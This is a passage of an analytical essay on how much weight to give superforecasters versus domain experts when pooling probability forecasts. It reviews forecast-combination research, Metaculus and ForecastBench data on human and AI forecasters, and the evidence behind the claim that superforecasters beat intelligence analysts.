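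However, knowing that experts differ is easier than finding the right weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of the questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them, their weights ranged from 0 to 1.

The results are also hard to apply to probabilities. Hanea and colleagues point out that the evidence for performance weights comes from estimates of continuous quantities, and that measuring someone's skill with event probabilities takes many more calibration questions. A yes-or-no outcome contains less information about a forecast than a numerical outcome does.

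Most of the improvement in point forecasts that Cooke and colleagues found came from pooling the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians. The average of the medians typically had errors 1.65 times those of the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times those of the median of the equally weighted one. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that equal weighting had errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting. Pooling distributions offers no such gain for a yes-or-no event, because a single probability is already the whole distribution.

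Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, goes further, arguing that nobody should average experts' point estimates of quantities because extreme errors are so common that the averages may never converge. This is less of a worry for probabilities, which can't be off by more than 1.

The classical model weights individual experts within a panel, while the fixed-weight rule divides the weight between two groups. Colson and Cooke see a parallel between the model and the Good Judgment Project, which in effect gave zero weight to the 98% of participants who were not superforecasters. That supports favouring proven forecasters over other forecasters, but it is little help in deciding how to weight them against domain experts, because the people filtered out were not domain experts.

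### The forecast combination puzzle

In economics, researchers have repeatedly found that a simple average of forecasts does at least as well as one with carefully estimated weights. This is surprising if measured skill is so useful, and in 2004 Stock and Watson named it the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best schemes in Stock and Watson's comparison were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data. In the M4 competition, which involved 100,000 time series, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series.

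The usual explanation is estimation error. The best weights beat equal weights in theory, but they are unknown and have to be estimated. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) shows that errors in weights estimated from limited data can be enough to explain the result. *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) adds that estimating the weights can bias the combination even when every individual forecast is unbiased, and that it also increases the combination's variance.

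The example from the start of the section shows how large the error can be. Suppose the true best weight is 0.875 and someone estimates it from 40 resolved questions. On each question, the difference between the two groups' Brier scores has a standard deviation of about 0.165. Averaging over 40 questions reduces this to 0.026. The formula then divides by 2D, which is 0.08, so the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.33. A 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to well past 1. Narrowing it to 0.1 on either side would take about 1,700 questions, and more if many of them depended on the same war or election.

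The next table compares three ways of setting w when the two groups' probabilities differ by 20 points on every question. It shows how much higher the Brier score on new questions is, on average, than the best pool's. The first case has a best weight of 0.875, and the second has two equally skilled groups.

| Way of setting w | Excess if the best w is 0.875 | Excess if the best w is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
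| Equal shares | 0.0056 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0.7 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 |
| Estimated from 40 questions, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0034 |

Estimating the weight does better than equal weights when one group is much better than the other, but worse when the groups are equally good. A fixed weight of 0.7 on superforecasters does better than the estimated weight in both cases. This result depends on 0.7 being a reasonable guess, and the fixed weight would do badly if the experts were much better. If the best weight were 0.1, using 0.7 instead would increase the error by 0.0144.

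Choosing weights from real data also takes long records. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, proposes a statistical test for deciding when to abandon the simple average. In a simulated example, one of two judges has four times the error variance of the other. The best weight on the better judge is 0.86, but with ten judgments from each the test gives a p-value of 0.34, far too high to reject equal weights. The paper also applies the test to professional economists' forecasts for the euro area. About 32 judgments per forecaster were enough to trust optimal weights for inflation, and about 48 for unemployment. Contribution weights needed about 40 for unemployment and fewer for inflation. These are again forecasts of quantities, so yes-or-no questions would probably require more judgments.

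Estimation error may be only part of the reason equal weights are hard to beat. *From Many Models, One* (2025) cites work by Elliott and Liao showing that, under realistic conditions, the best weights may gain little over equal weights even without estimation error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard tests can't tell the two apart, because variation in the underlying forecasts is much larger than the effect of the weights. A similar problem arises with superforecasters and experts. In the example, a w of 0.7 beats equal shares by 0.0044, but it would take more than 200 questions for that difference to exceed two standard errors.

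Qian, Rolling and colleagues think, in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), that part of the trouble comes from confusing two goals, doing about as well as the best single forecaster without knowing who that is and beating all of the forecasters. Methods designed for one goal can fail at the other. They propose a method that includes the simple average among the candidate forecasts, so that it can fall back on that average.

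The puzzle is an argument against estimated weights, though it is often taken as one against unequal weights in general. A weight of 0.7 chosen without fitting it to data has no estimation error, although it can still be wrong. The problem should also be milder with two groups, which require estimating only one weight, than with a panel of ten forecasters, which requires estimating nine. But if someone tries many values on past questions and then fixes the weight at whichever one did best, that weight is estimated and the puzzle applies in full.

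### Updating the weight

Instead of fixing w, one can revise it after every outcome. If w is the probability that the superforecasters have the right model, Bayes' rule gives

$$w' = \frac{w\,L_s}{w\,L_s + (1-w)\,L_e}$$

where L_s and L_e are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

In the usual example, superforecasters give 10%, experts give 40% and w is 0.7, so the pool is 19%. If the event happens, the weight falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.12), or about 0.37. If it doesn't, L_s is 0.9 and L_e is 0.6, so the weight rises to 0.78. If both groups gave the same probabilities on the next question, the pool would be 28.9% in the first case and 16.7% in the second. The surprising outcome moves the weight much more than the expected one does. One can run the same calculation on real AI questions that have resolved.

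Updating the weight by Bayes' rule is right if exactly one of the groups is right, but it can make the pool much less accurate if neither is. Suppose events of some kind happen 28% of the time, the superforecasters always say 20% and the experts always say 40%. A w of 0.6 gives exactly 28%. But Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the group that has predicted better, even when a mixture would be more accurate than either, and here the superforecasters are slightly better. After 500 questions and 140 events, the evidence favours them by about 680 to 1. A weight that began at 0.7 is now above 0.999, and the pool stays close to 20%. If w had stayed at 0.7, the pool would have been 26%, which is much closer to the true rate.

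*Local prediction pools* (Oelrich, Villani and Ankargren, 2021) notes that Bayesian model averaging, the standard method of weighting models by their probability of being true, puts all its weight on one model given enough data, even when every model is wrong. Weights chosen to maximise the combined forecast's past score typically keep more than one model. The paper also uses a scaling factor to control how strongly the weights respond to past performance. A factor of zero gives equal weights, and a very high factor gives all the weight to the best past performer.

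Other updating methods don't assume that any forecaster is right. The online methods in *From Many Models, One* adjust the weights as losses accumulate, and they limit how far the combined forecast's total loss can exceed that of the best single forecaster. They need a steady stream of outcomes, so they work for forecasts about next quarter's economy but not for forecasts about the next century.

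### What fixing the weight gains and loses

A fixed weight is easy to explain and check. Anyone who has the two estimates can calculate the pooled probability and see how it changes with a w of 0.5 or 0.9. The classical model requires much more from its users. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe it as fairly demanding. Cooke and colleagues say that finding qualified analysts is the hardest part, and that an official who can't explain a method to their superiors is unlikely to adopt it.

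Fixing w in advance also prevents overfitting. Suppose the best weight is 0.875, but chance makes 0.55 look best on a set of 40 questions. On those questions, 0.55 scores about 0.004 better than 0.875, but on new questions it scores about 0.004 worse. The larger a fitted weight's advantage over the true best weight on old data, the worse it will do on new data. If the weight is announced beforehand, its first test gives a score that fitting hasn't inflated.

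The main drawback of a fixed weight is that it isn't updated as questions resolve. If the best weight is 0.875, a w of 0.7 continues to lose 0.0012 per question, while an estimated weight improves with more data. In the example, the estimated weight overtakes the fixed one after roughly 85 resolved questions. The groups' skill may also change. If experts got better at giving probabilities, or superforecasters started using the experts' published forecasts, a w chosen ten years earlier would be out of date, and the rule would not correct it.

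The other drawback of a fixed weight is that it treats all subjects alike. Oelrich and colleagues call a single weight for each forecaster a global pool, and point out that it assumes forecasters' relative skill is the same under all conditions. They instead base the weights on past performance in similar conditions, and use equal weights where there is no relevant record.

The loss from using one weight for every subject depends on how much the best weight varies between subjects. Suppose it is 0.9 for geopolitics and 0.5 for pandemics, with equal numbers of questions on each and D at 0.04 for both. A constant 0.7 then loses 0.0016 per question compared with using the best weight for each subject. Estimating each weight separately from 20 resolved questions would lose about 0.0045 on average. Separate weights are a good idea in principle, but they need a longer record than most subjects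 have, and logically connected questions still have to share the same weight.

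## Extra weight on proven forecasters against the plain average

A weight of 0.7 on superforecasters is a compromise between using only the best forecasters and weighting everyone equally. Researchers have compared such schemes by combining old forecasts in different ways and scoring each combination against what happened. Most of this work weights individuals within one crowd, so it doesn't directly test giving a group a fixed share of the weight. It does show how much accuracy improves when people with good records get more weight, and whether including people without such records also helps.

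### Weighting people by what they add

The most favourable result for extra weight comes from Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*. They analysed probabilities from 1,233 volunteers on a website called Forecasting ACE, which covered politics, business, military affairs and other subjects. Their first analysis used 104 events and concentrated on the 420 people who had answered at least ten of them. They weighted people in five steps:

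1. Average everybody's probabilities for an event and score the result from 0 to 100. For yes-or-no events the score is 100 × (1 − Brier score), so higher is better.
2. Take one person out, average the rest and score that.
3. Subtract the second score from the first. The difference, averaged over all the events the person answered, is that person's contribution.
4. Drop everyone whose contribution isn't positive.
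5. Give the others weights in proportion to their contributions, and use the weighted average for new events.

Suppose four people assign probabilities of 90%, 40%, 40% and 30% to an event that happens. Their average is 50%, which scores 75. Without the first person, the average would be 36.7% and the score 59.9, so the first person's contribution is +15.1. Without the last person, the score would be 81.2, so that person's contribution is −6.2.

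To test the weights, Budescu and Chen left out one event at a time, calculated the weights from the other 103, and scored the combined forecast on the missing event. Converted to Brier scores, their results were:

| Scheme | People included | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, everyone | 1,233 | 0.164 |
| Equal weights, at least ten events answered | 420 | 0.163 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 220 | 0.135 |
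| Weights by contribution | 220 | 0.117 |
| Weights by own past accuracy | 420 | 0.227 |
| Weights by own past accuracy, most accurate only | 220 | 0.199 |

Contribution weights lowered the crowd's Brier score by 28%. About 60% of that gain came from choosing whom to include, since an equally weighted average of the 220 positive contributors was already 17% better than the average of all 420. Under a logarithmic score, the gain from contribution weights was only 7%.

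Weighting people by their own accuracy made the crowd's forecasts less accurate than weighting everyone equally. Budescu and Chen's explanation is that forecasters tend to be right and wrong together, so a person's own score is little evidence of whether they know something the others don't. The volunteers also chose which events to forecast, so those who chose easy ones would score well. The loss is still surprisingly large. Weights simply proportional to these scores would be fairly equal and give nearly the same result as equal weights, so the scheme presumably put most of the weight on a few people.

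This may not apply to superforecasters, who earned their title through accuracy over seasons of more than 100 questions. The 420 volunteers had forecast an average of only 23 events each, and accuracy is a much better guide to skill over a longer record.

Budescu and Chen then tried the method on 90 later events, recalculating the weights after each one resolved. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of them. They report a 39% improvement, although their average scores of 83.56 and 87.90 imply about 26% by the measure used for the first 104 events. On the 16 economic events, the weighted forecast did worse than the plain average.

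Their second study used professional economists' forecasts for the euro area. Contribution weights reduced the remaining error for inflation by about 7%. For GDP growth they barely helped, and both the weighted and unweighted forecasts did worse than giving the same probability to each of the seven possible ranges. Reweighting a crowd can't help much if nobody in it has much skill on the subject.

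### Using only the best

Selecting the top contributors and weighting them equally also improved the inflation forecasts. As Budescu and Chen cut the group down to its top contributors, the forecasts kept improving until six people remained. An equal average of those six had about 11% less error than the average of everyone. In groups of fewer than 16, equal weights beat contribution weights, and with fewer than three people the result was worse than the whole crowd's. However, nobody choosing a group size in advance would have known to pick six.

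Mannes, Soll and Larrick reached a similar conclusion in 2014 by ranking forecasters on past accuracy alone. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) reports that in the 2014 study, small groups of the most accurate economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters beat the full panel on an index of seven economic variables. Groups of about 5 to 13 economists did best, and Mannes and colleagues recommend using the top five.

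Olsson and Loveday compared ten ways of choosing a small group of forecasters, using US and euro-area forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. They ran 30 trials, each with a different combination of variable, region, period and forecast horizon. The next table shows the small group's mean squared error divided by the whole panel's, so a figure below 1 means the small group had the lower error.

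| How the group was chosen | Average size | Error relative to the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate over the whole record | 2.8 | 1.01 |
| Most accurate over the last four quarters | 2.6 | 0.84 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 20.3 | 0.89 |
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 20.3 | 0.96 |
| Removing people one by one while the group improves | 10.3 | 0.74 |

The best method starts with everyone and repeatedly removes the forecaster whose removal most improves the group's past accuracy. It beat the full panel in 90% of trials. Here too, weighting the positive contributors did less well than averaging them equally, at least when the weights came from a single quarter. The results for short records may be too good, because many of the forecasts looked a year or more ahead, and errors on last quarter's long-range forecasts wouldn't normally be known in time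 for the next survey.

With a much bigger crowd, the best group can be much bigger too. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri studied 61,635 fantasy soccer managers, who run imaginary teams of real professionals. Each week a manager picks a captain, whose points count double. Goldstein and colleagues predicted each manager's skill from earlier seasons and counted captain choices as votes. Copying a random manager's captain every week would have scored 212 points over the 2012/13 season, and copying the whole crowd's favourite would have scored about 280. The favourite of any group made up of the top 10,000 managers or fewer would have scored more than 300, although 93% of the top 10,000 didn't reach 300 on their own.

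Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when another voter helps. Let μ be a voter's chance of being right minus one half. If everyone's votes are equally noisy, adding one more person to a group of k improves the group's decision when

$$\frac{\mu_{k+1}}{\bar\mu_k} \ge \sqrt{k^2+k}-k$$

where the bar marks the average of the existing members. For large groups the right-hand side is close to one half. If the members are right 70% of the time on average, someone who is right 60% of the time is worth adding, but someone who is right 59% of the time is not. Goldstein and colleagues summarise the rule as adding people who are "not half bad".

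That rule assumes that all votes count equally. If votes can have different weights and people's errors are independent, there is no need to exclude anyone who does better than chance, because a weak forecaster can get a small weight instead. So in theory, giving the best forecasters extra weight should beat selection. But in the soccer data, weighting votes by predicted skill, on either of two scales, improved the results only slightly.

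The weaker forecaster should sometimes get no weight, even under a flexible scheme. If the better forecasters have already seen what the others know and allowed for it, counting the others again gives their information too much weight. Goldstein and colleagues show that the best weight on the weaker forecaster can then be negative. This could easily happen when superforecasters read the experts' published estimates before giving their own.

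### The best forecasters on Metaculus

Data from Metaculus are less favourable to selection, and they have the advantage of being probabilities of yes-or-no events. An employee of the platform re-scored its resolved questions, of which 1,033 had at least 50 forecasters and 175 had at least 200. For each question, the employee ranked the participants by their reputation before it opened. Reputation on Metaculus reflects how many points someone has earned relative to other users. The comparison then covered several combinations:

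- the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 forecasters;
- everybody except those forecasters;
- the whole crowd;
- the Metaculus Prediction, an algorithm that gives more weight to people with better records and then extremizes the result.

The first three used the same formula as the platform's Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

The best forecasters never clearly beat the whole crowd, and on questions with at least 100 participants they did worse on average. The top five did worse even than the crowd without them. Groups of the best 20 or more beat the rest of the crowd, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Reputation reflected some skill, since groups of randomly chosen forecasters scored much worse than the best. Yet removing the forecasters with the lowest reputations also made the crowd slightly worse. The Metaculus Prediction beat all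 of these in most comparisons.

These results count against giving the best forecasters all the weight, but not against giving them extra weight. In a plain average of a crowd of 200, the top 30 get 15% of the weight. On questions where the top 30 and the rest were about equally accurate, the formula for the best weight would give each group 50%. The comparison didn't test that weighting. The Metaculus Prediction came closest, because it gives more weight to forecasters with good records without ignoring anyone, but it also extremizes, so its success can't be credited to the weights alone.

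Metaculus's scoring may also have disadvantaged the small groups. A forecast counts for the whole time a question is open, which can be years. A large crowd always has somebody reacting to the latest news, while the forecasts of ten good people may be months old. One reader suggested that this could explain the entire result, and the employee agreed that it probably explained a sizeable part of it. A survey that asks everybody on the same day, which is the usual setting for the fixed-weight rule, wouldn't have this problem.

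The top Metaculus users also weren't chosen the way superforecasters were. Their reputation depends partly on how much they take part, and new users start with a score of −0.5, so removing the lowest scores may mostly remove newcomers. No one put the top users in teams or paid them to work on particular questions.

Selection works much better when the rest of the crowd is poor. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares AI forecasting bots with ten Metaculus Pros, whom the platform recruits from its best human forecasters. On a scale where 0 means as good as the team of Pros, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Any hobbyist can enter a bot, so presumably many of the 274 were bad enough to fail the "half bad" test.

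### Linear and logarithmic pools on real questions

Metaculus data also provide a direct comparison of pooling methods. On 856 resolved questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily in every case, the scores were:

| Pooling method | Brier score | Logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.391 |

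On a more recent set of 330 questions, the Brier scores were 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094, in the same order. The logarithmic pool's advantage is consistent but small, and smaller on the recent questions. Seaver's 1978 experiments showed hardly any difference between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds, possibly because few of the probabilities were extreme.

Part of the advantage may come simply from more confident forecasts. Fitting a smooth distribution to all the probabilities people gave on a question and taking its median pushes the average slightly towards 0 or 1. On the 856 questions this scored 0.118, most of the way from the score for averaging probabilities to the score for averaging log-odds.

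These pools combine many individuals, so the results apply mainly to the first stage of the fixed-weight rule. They suggest that averaging log-odds within each group could do a little better than taking the median. They are a weaker guide to combining the two group estimates afterwards.

A method can also do best on one platform by accident. The geometric mean of probabilities, as opposed to odds, did best on Metaculus for a while because it gives a lower figure than the geometric mean of odds unless everyone agrees, and Metaculus users had been giving events probabilities that were too high. If the platform had worded every question so that each "yes" became a "no", the same method would have made the forecasts worse. The advantage was gone when the method's proponent later repeated the test with more questions.

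### The dispute over extremizing

According to AI Impacts, the Good Judgment Project's algorithm gave more weight to forecasters who had good records and updated often, then extremized the result by an amount that depended on how diverse and sophisticated the forecasters were. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues found that extremizing an average of log-odds worked well. But AI Impacts quotes an expert who thought, based on more recent data, that the algorithm's success with extremizing had been a fluke.

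A few years of data might not settle whether extremizing improves forecasts. Suppose a pooled forecast is 80% and extremizing raises it to 94%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.040 to 0.004. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.640 to 0.884. The loss is nearly seven times as large as the gain but rarer, so a lucky run without losses makes extremizing look better than it is. Extremizing improves the average score only if such events happen more than 87% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts.

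Evidence from AI forecasters on extremizing is mixed. Fitting a correction curve to the Metaculus bots' past forecasts improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But among the most successful bots in an autumn 2025 tournament, those whose makers had limited how high or low their probabilities could go tended to score higher. Such limits protect against occasional confident mistakes, which extremizing makes worse.

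The case for extremizing seems weaker for a pool of superforecasters and experts than for a crowd of volunteers. Superforecasters are less likely to be individually underconfident, and those who read the same sources as the experts have much of the same information.

### Superforecasters, the public and AI

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares superforecasters with other forecasters on two kinds of questions. It generates dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2024, members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions. The superforecasters' median ranked first and the public's median second, ahead of every AI model.

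AI models then quickly passed the public, whose median had dropped to 22nd place by October 2025. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

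The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, searches for information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. With p-values this high, the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either.

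The superforecasters' forecasts were by then two years old, so the two sides had answered different questions, and the comparison relied on statistical adjustments for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. A model can also score well on market questions by copying the price, and Good Judgment cited an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown.

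Metaculus has a more recent comparison, because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots every season. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the Pros by 20 points per question, a highly significant gap. Wilson reports that by summer 2026 the gap was only 0.26 points (p = 0.935), though four Pros still beat every individual bot. Bots also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, but de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, considers that more an exhibition than a strict test. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

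### Beating the market price

A market price is a kind of crowd estimate, so ForecastBench's market questions can also show whether superforecasters know more than a crowd. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Nearly all were AI systems, and the superforecasters' median counted as one forecaster. Of the 527, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, some of which would look significant by chance.

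Without the correction, two forecasters stood out: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that neither p-value needs correcting because other people had named both forecasters beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out for its high score on the same leaderboard.

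The test was also stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. Forecasters saw a price that was ten days old when their forecasts were due, but the benchmark compared them with the price on the due date. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one. A forecaster could therefore improve on the price it saw and still do worse than the newer one. On the published leaderboard, 75% of entries did no better than copying the older price would have, and 88% did no better than the newer one.

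On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market price scored 0.100, a lead of 0.017 for the superforecasters (95% interval about 0.002 to 0.035). The formula for the best weight can be applied here with the market in place of the experts. If the superforecasters' probabilities typically differed from the market's by 21 percentage points, the best weight on the superforecasters would be 0.7, with a range of 0.52 to 0.91 across the interval for the lead. If the typical difference was 13 points or less, the best weight would be 1. A smaller difference seems quite likely, because the superforecasters had seen a recent price and some of them relied on it.

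The leaderboard's index is a poor source for such calculations. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their lead over the market hadn't changed. The index depends partly on the market's average error over all questions, which had risen as new questions resolved. Dominus therefore recommends looking at the lead instead.

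### Whether superforecasters still need a special weight

If superforecasters should get extra weight because they are accurate, so should an equally accurate AI system. Averaging two equally good forecasters lowers the Brier score by a quarter of the mean squared difference between their forecasts. The reduction is 0.01 if they typically differ by 20 percentage points, but only about 0.0006 if they differ by 5, in which case one might as well use whichever is cheaper. A pool that reserved 70% for proven forecasters could give 35% to superforecasters and 35% to an AI system, leaving the experts' 30% unchanged.

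However, equally accurate sources can add different amounts to a pool, as Budescu and Chen's results showed. A company preprint by Vaticinus Research (2026), *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, tested how much information forecasts add to the market price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, it found that the leading general-purpose models added almost none, with no improvement as the models got larger. Superforecasters added more than ten times as much, although only one round of their forecasts was available. If a user already has a market price, adding superforecasters should therefore help more than adding a general-purpose model. Specialised systems such as Cassi's may do better, and the comparison could differ for questions without a market.

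Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and thinks AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. So there is no longer much reason to reserve the extra weight for humans on ordinary short-run questions, but there still seems to be reason to do so on conditional ones.

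Alexander reports that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. Weighting the two groups differently would not have given a much higher figure.

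## Superforecasters against experts on questions that have resolved

Most of the comparisons so far have been between good forecasters and either ordinary ones or a market. But a weight of 0.7 on superforecasters makes sense only if they are more accurate than domain experts on the same questions, because the formula for the best weight gives two equally accurate groups half each. Few studies have tested whether they are, and the most famous result didn't come from superforecasters alone.

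### The 30% claim

The often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30% goes back to a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius. He wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to secret data. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work at Good Judgment, write that they don't know what data Ignatius had seen.

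People usually cite an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues for the claim. Goldstein managed the forecasting tournament at IARPA and is not the Goldstein who studied fantasy soccer. Fewer than 20% of the study's 139 questions had closed when the column appeared, so the finished study can't have been the column's source.

The analysts in the study were users of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on a classified government network in 2010. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that users traded points rather than money and that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

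The other side consisted of Good Judgment Project volunteers who had entered their probabilities directly in surveys. An algorithm called All Surveys Logit took the latest forecasts from a selection of these volunteers, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and extremized the average. On the 139 questions, which ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the algorithm had an average Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the analysts' market. Good Judgment's reported 34.7% advantage comes from this comparison.

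The two sides therefore differed both in who was forecasting and in how the researchers combined the forecasts. The second difference seems to have mattered more. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, a research consultancy, found that the Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. In the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run Arb, put the Good Judgment Project's advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. If that figure compares the two markets, changing the forecasters would lower the score from 0.23 to about 0.21, which is less than a third of the gap, and changing how the forecasts were combined would account for the rest of the drop to 0.15.

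The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was worse than the analysts' market. The same crowd could therefore lose to the analysts or beat them by a third, depending on how the researchers combined its forecasts. This fits the project's wider results, in which the best surveys combined with the best algorithms often did as well as prediction markets or better, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Nobody knows how the analysts would have done if their forecasts had been combined in the same way.

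Several smaller differences also favoured the volunteers:

- Goldstein and colleagues chose All Surveys Logit after comparing about twenty methods on the data. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of it, so this probably didn't matter much.
- Their measure averaged each question's Brier score over the days it was open. When an event can close a question early, this measure rewards forecasters for overstating its probability. The volunteers in the surveys earned rewards under this measure, but the traders in the markets didn't.
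- The volunteers received gift cards for taking part.
- The analysts may have given secret information too much weight just because it was secret, a bias that has turned up in experiments.

### Where the superforecasters were

All Surveys Logit used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The study had no superforecaster-only pool, so it can't show by how much superforecasters would have beaten the analysts. Like many others, Arb at first described the result as a victory for superforecasters, but it corrected the review after Good Judgment confirmed the point.

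Some indirect evidence comes from a prediction market that the project set up a year later for superforecasters only. Good Judgment's chief data scientist found no significant difference in accuracy between that market and the All Surveys Logit algorithm. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler combine this finding with the previous year's result, in which the algorithm beat the analysts' market by 34.7%. If both results held on the same questions, a market of superforecasters would have beaten a market of analysts by about a third, and a difference in method could not explain the gap.

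That would be strong evidence, but each step is uncertain. The questions changed between the two years, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be fairly large. AI Impacts quotes a similar comparison, in which superforecasters outperformed the project's own public market by about 25 or 30%, but that comparison, too, seems to be between surveys and a market.

It is also unclear whether the analysts were domain experts on the questions they answered. A commenter on Arb's review points out that intelligence analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions covered the whole world, so someone who follows politics in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble for fun. But the analysts had volunteered, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) suggests that analysts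 who volunteer may be better forecasters than their colleagues.

The alternative is to score what analysts write in their reports, which is harder because reports rarely contain probabilities. Other researchers had people read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities the analysts had in mind. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and correlated almost perfectly with the accuracy of their own forecasts of the same events, so the scores may reflect the readers' forecasting skill as much as the reports' accuracy. Giving experts a weight of 0.3 therefore requires experts who are willing to state probabilities.

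Karger's summary of the Good Judgment Project in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris is much more cautious than the 30% claim. Karger says the project showed that ordinary people could be as accurate as experts, or maybe more accurate, in some domains.

### Other direct comparisons

Arb looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found few, many of them hard to interpret. The reviewers were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but less confident that they beat experts. In several studies, the experts had goals other than accuracy or were too few to form a good crowd.

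Even Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the book behind much of the scepticism about experts, doesn't show that clever generalists match specialists, though many readers remember it that way. One of Arb's reviewers checked and found that the "dilettantes" in the main experiment were also experts with doctorates, answering questions outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than either group.

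Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021). In the original experiment, 562 volunteers spent 15 months forecasting outbreaks of 19 diseases, with 61 questions and 217 possible answers. In the extension, experienced forecasters did about 3% better than public health experts, and people who were both did best. Leech and Yagudin note that the experts had volunteered for a forecasting contest, so the result may understate the forecasters' advantage over experts in general. The experienced forecasters weren't officially superforecasters, which could also make the gap too small.

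If the experts' Brier score is 0.20 and the two groups' probabilities differ by 20 percentage points on every question, the formula for the best weight converts these percentages into values of w. The last two columns give how much higher the pool's score is than it would be at the best permitted weight.

| Superforecasters' advantage | Best weight on them | Loss at w = 0.5 | Loss at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
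| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| 3% | 0.575 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 35% | 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0126 |

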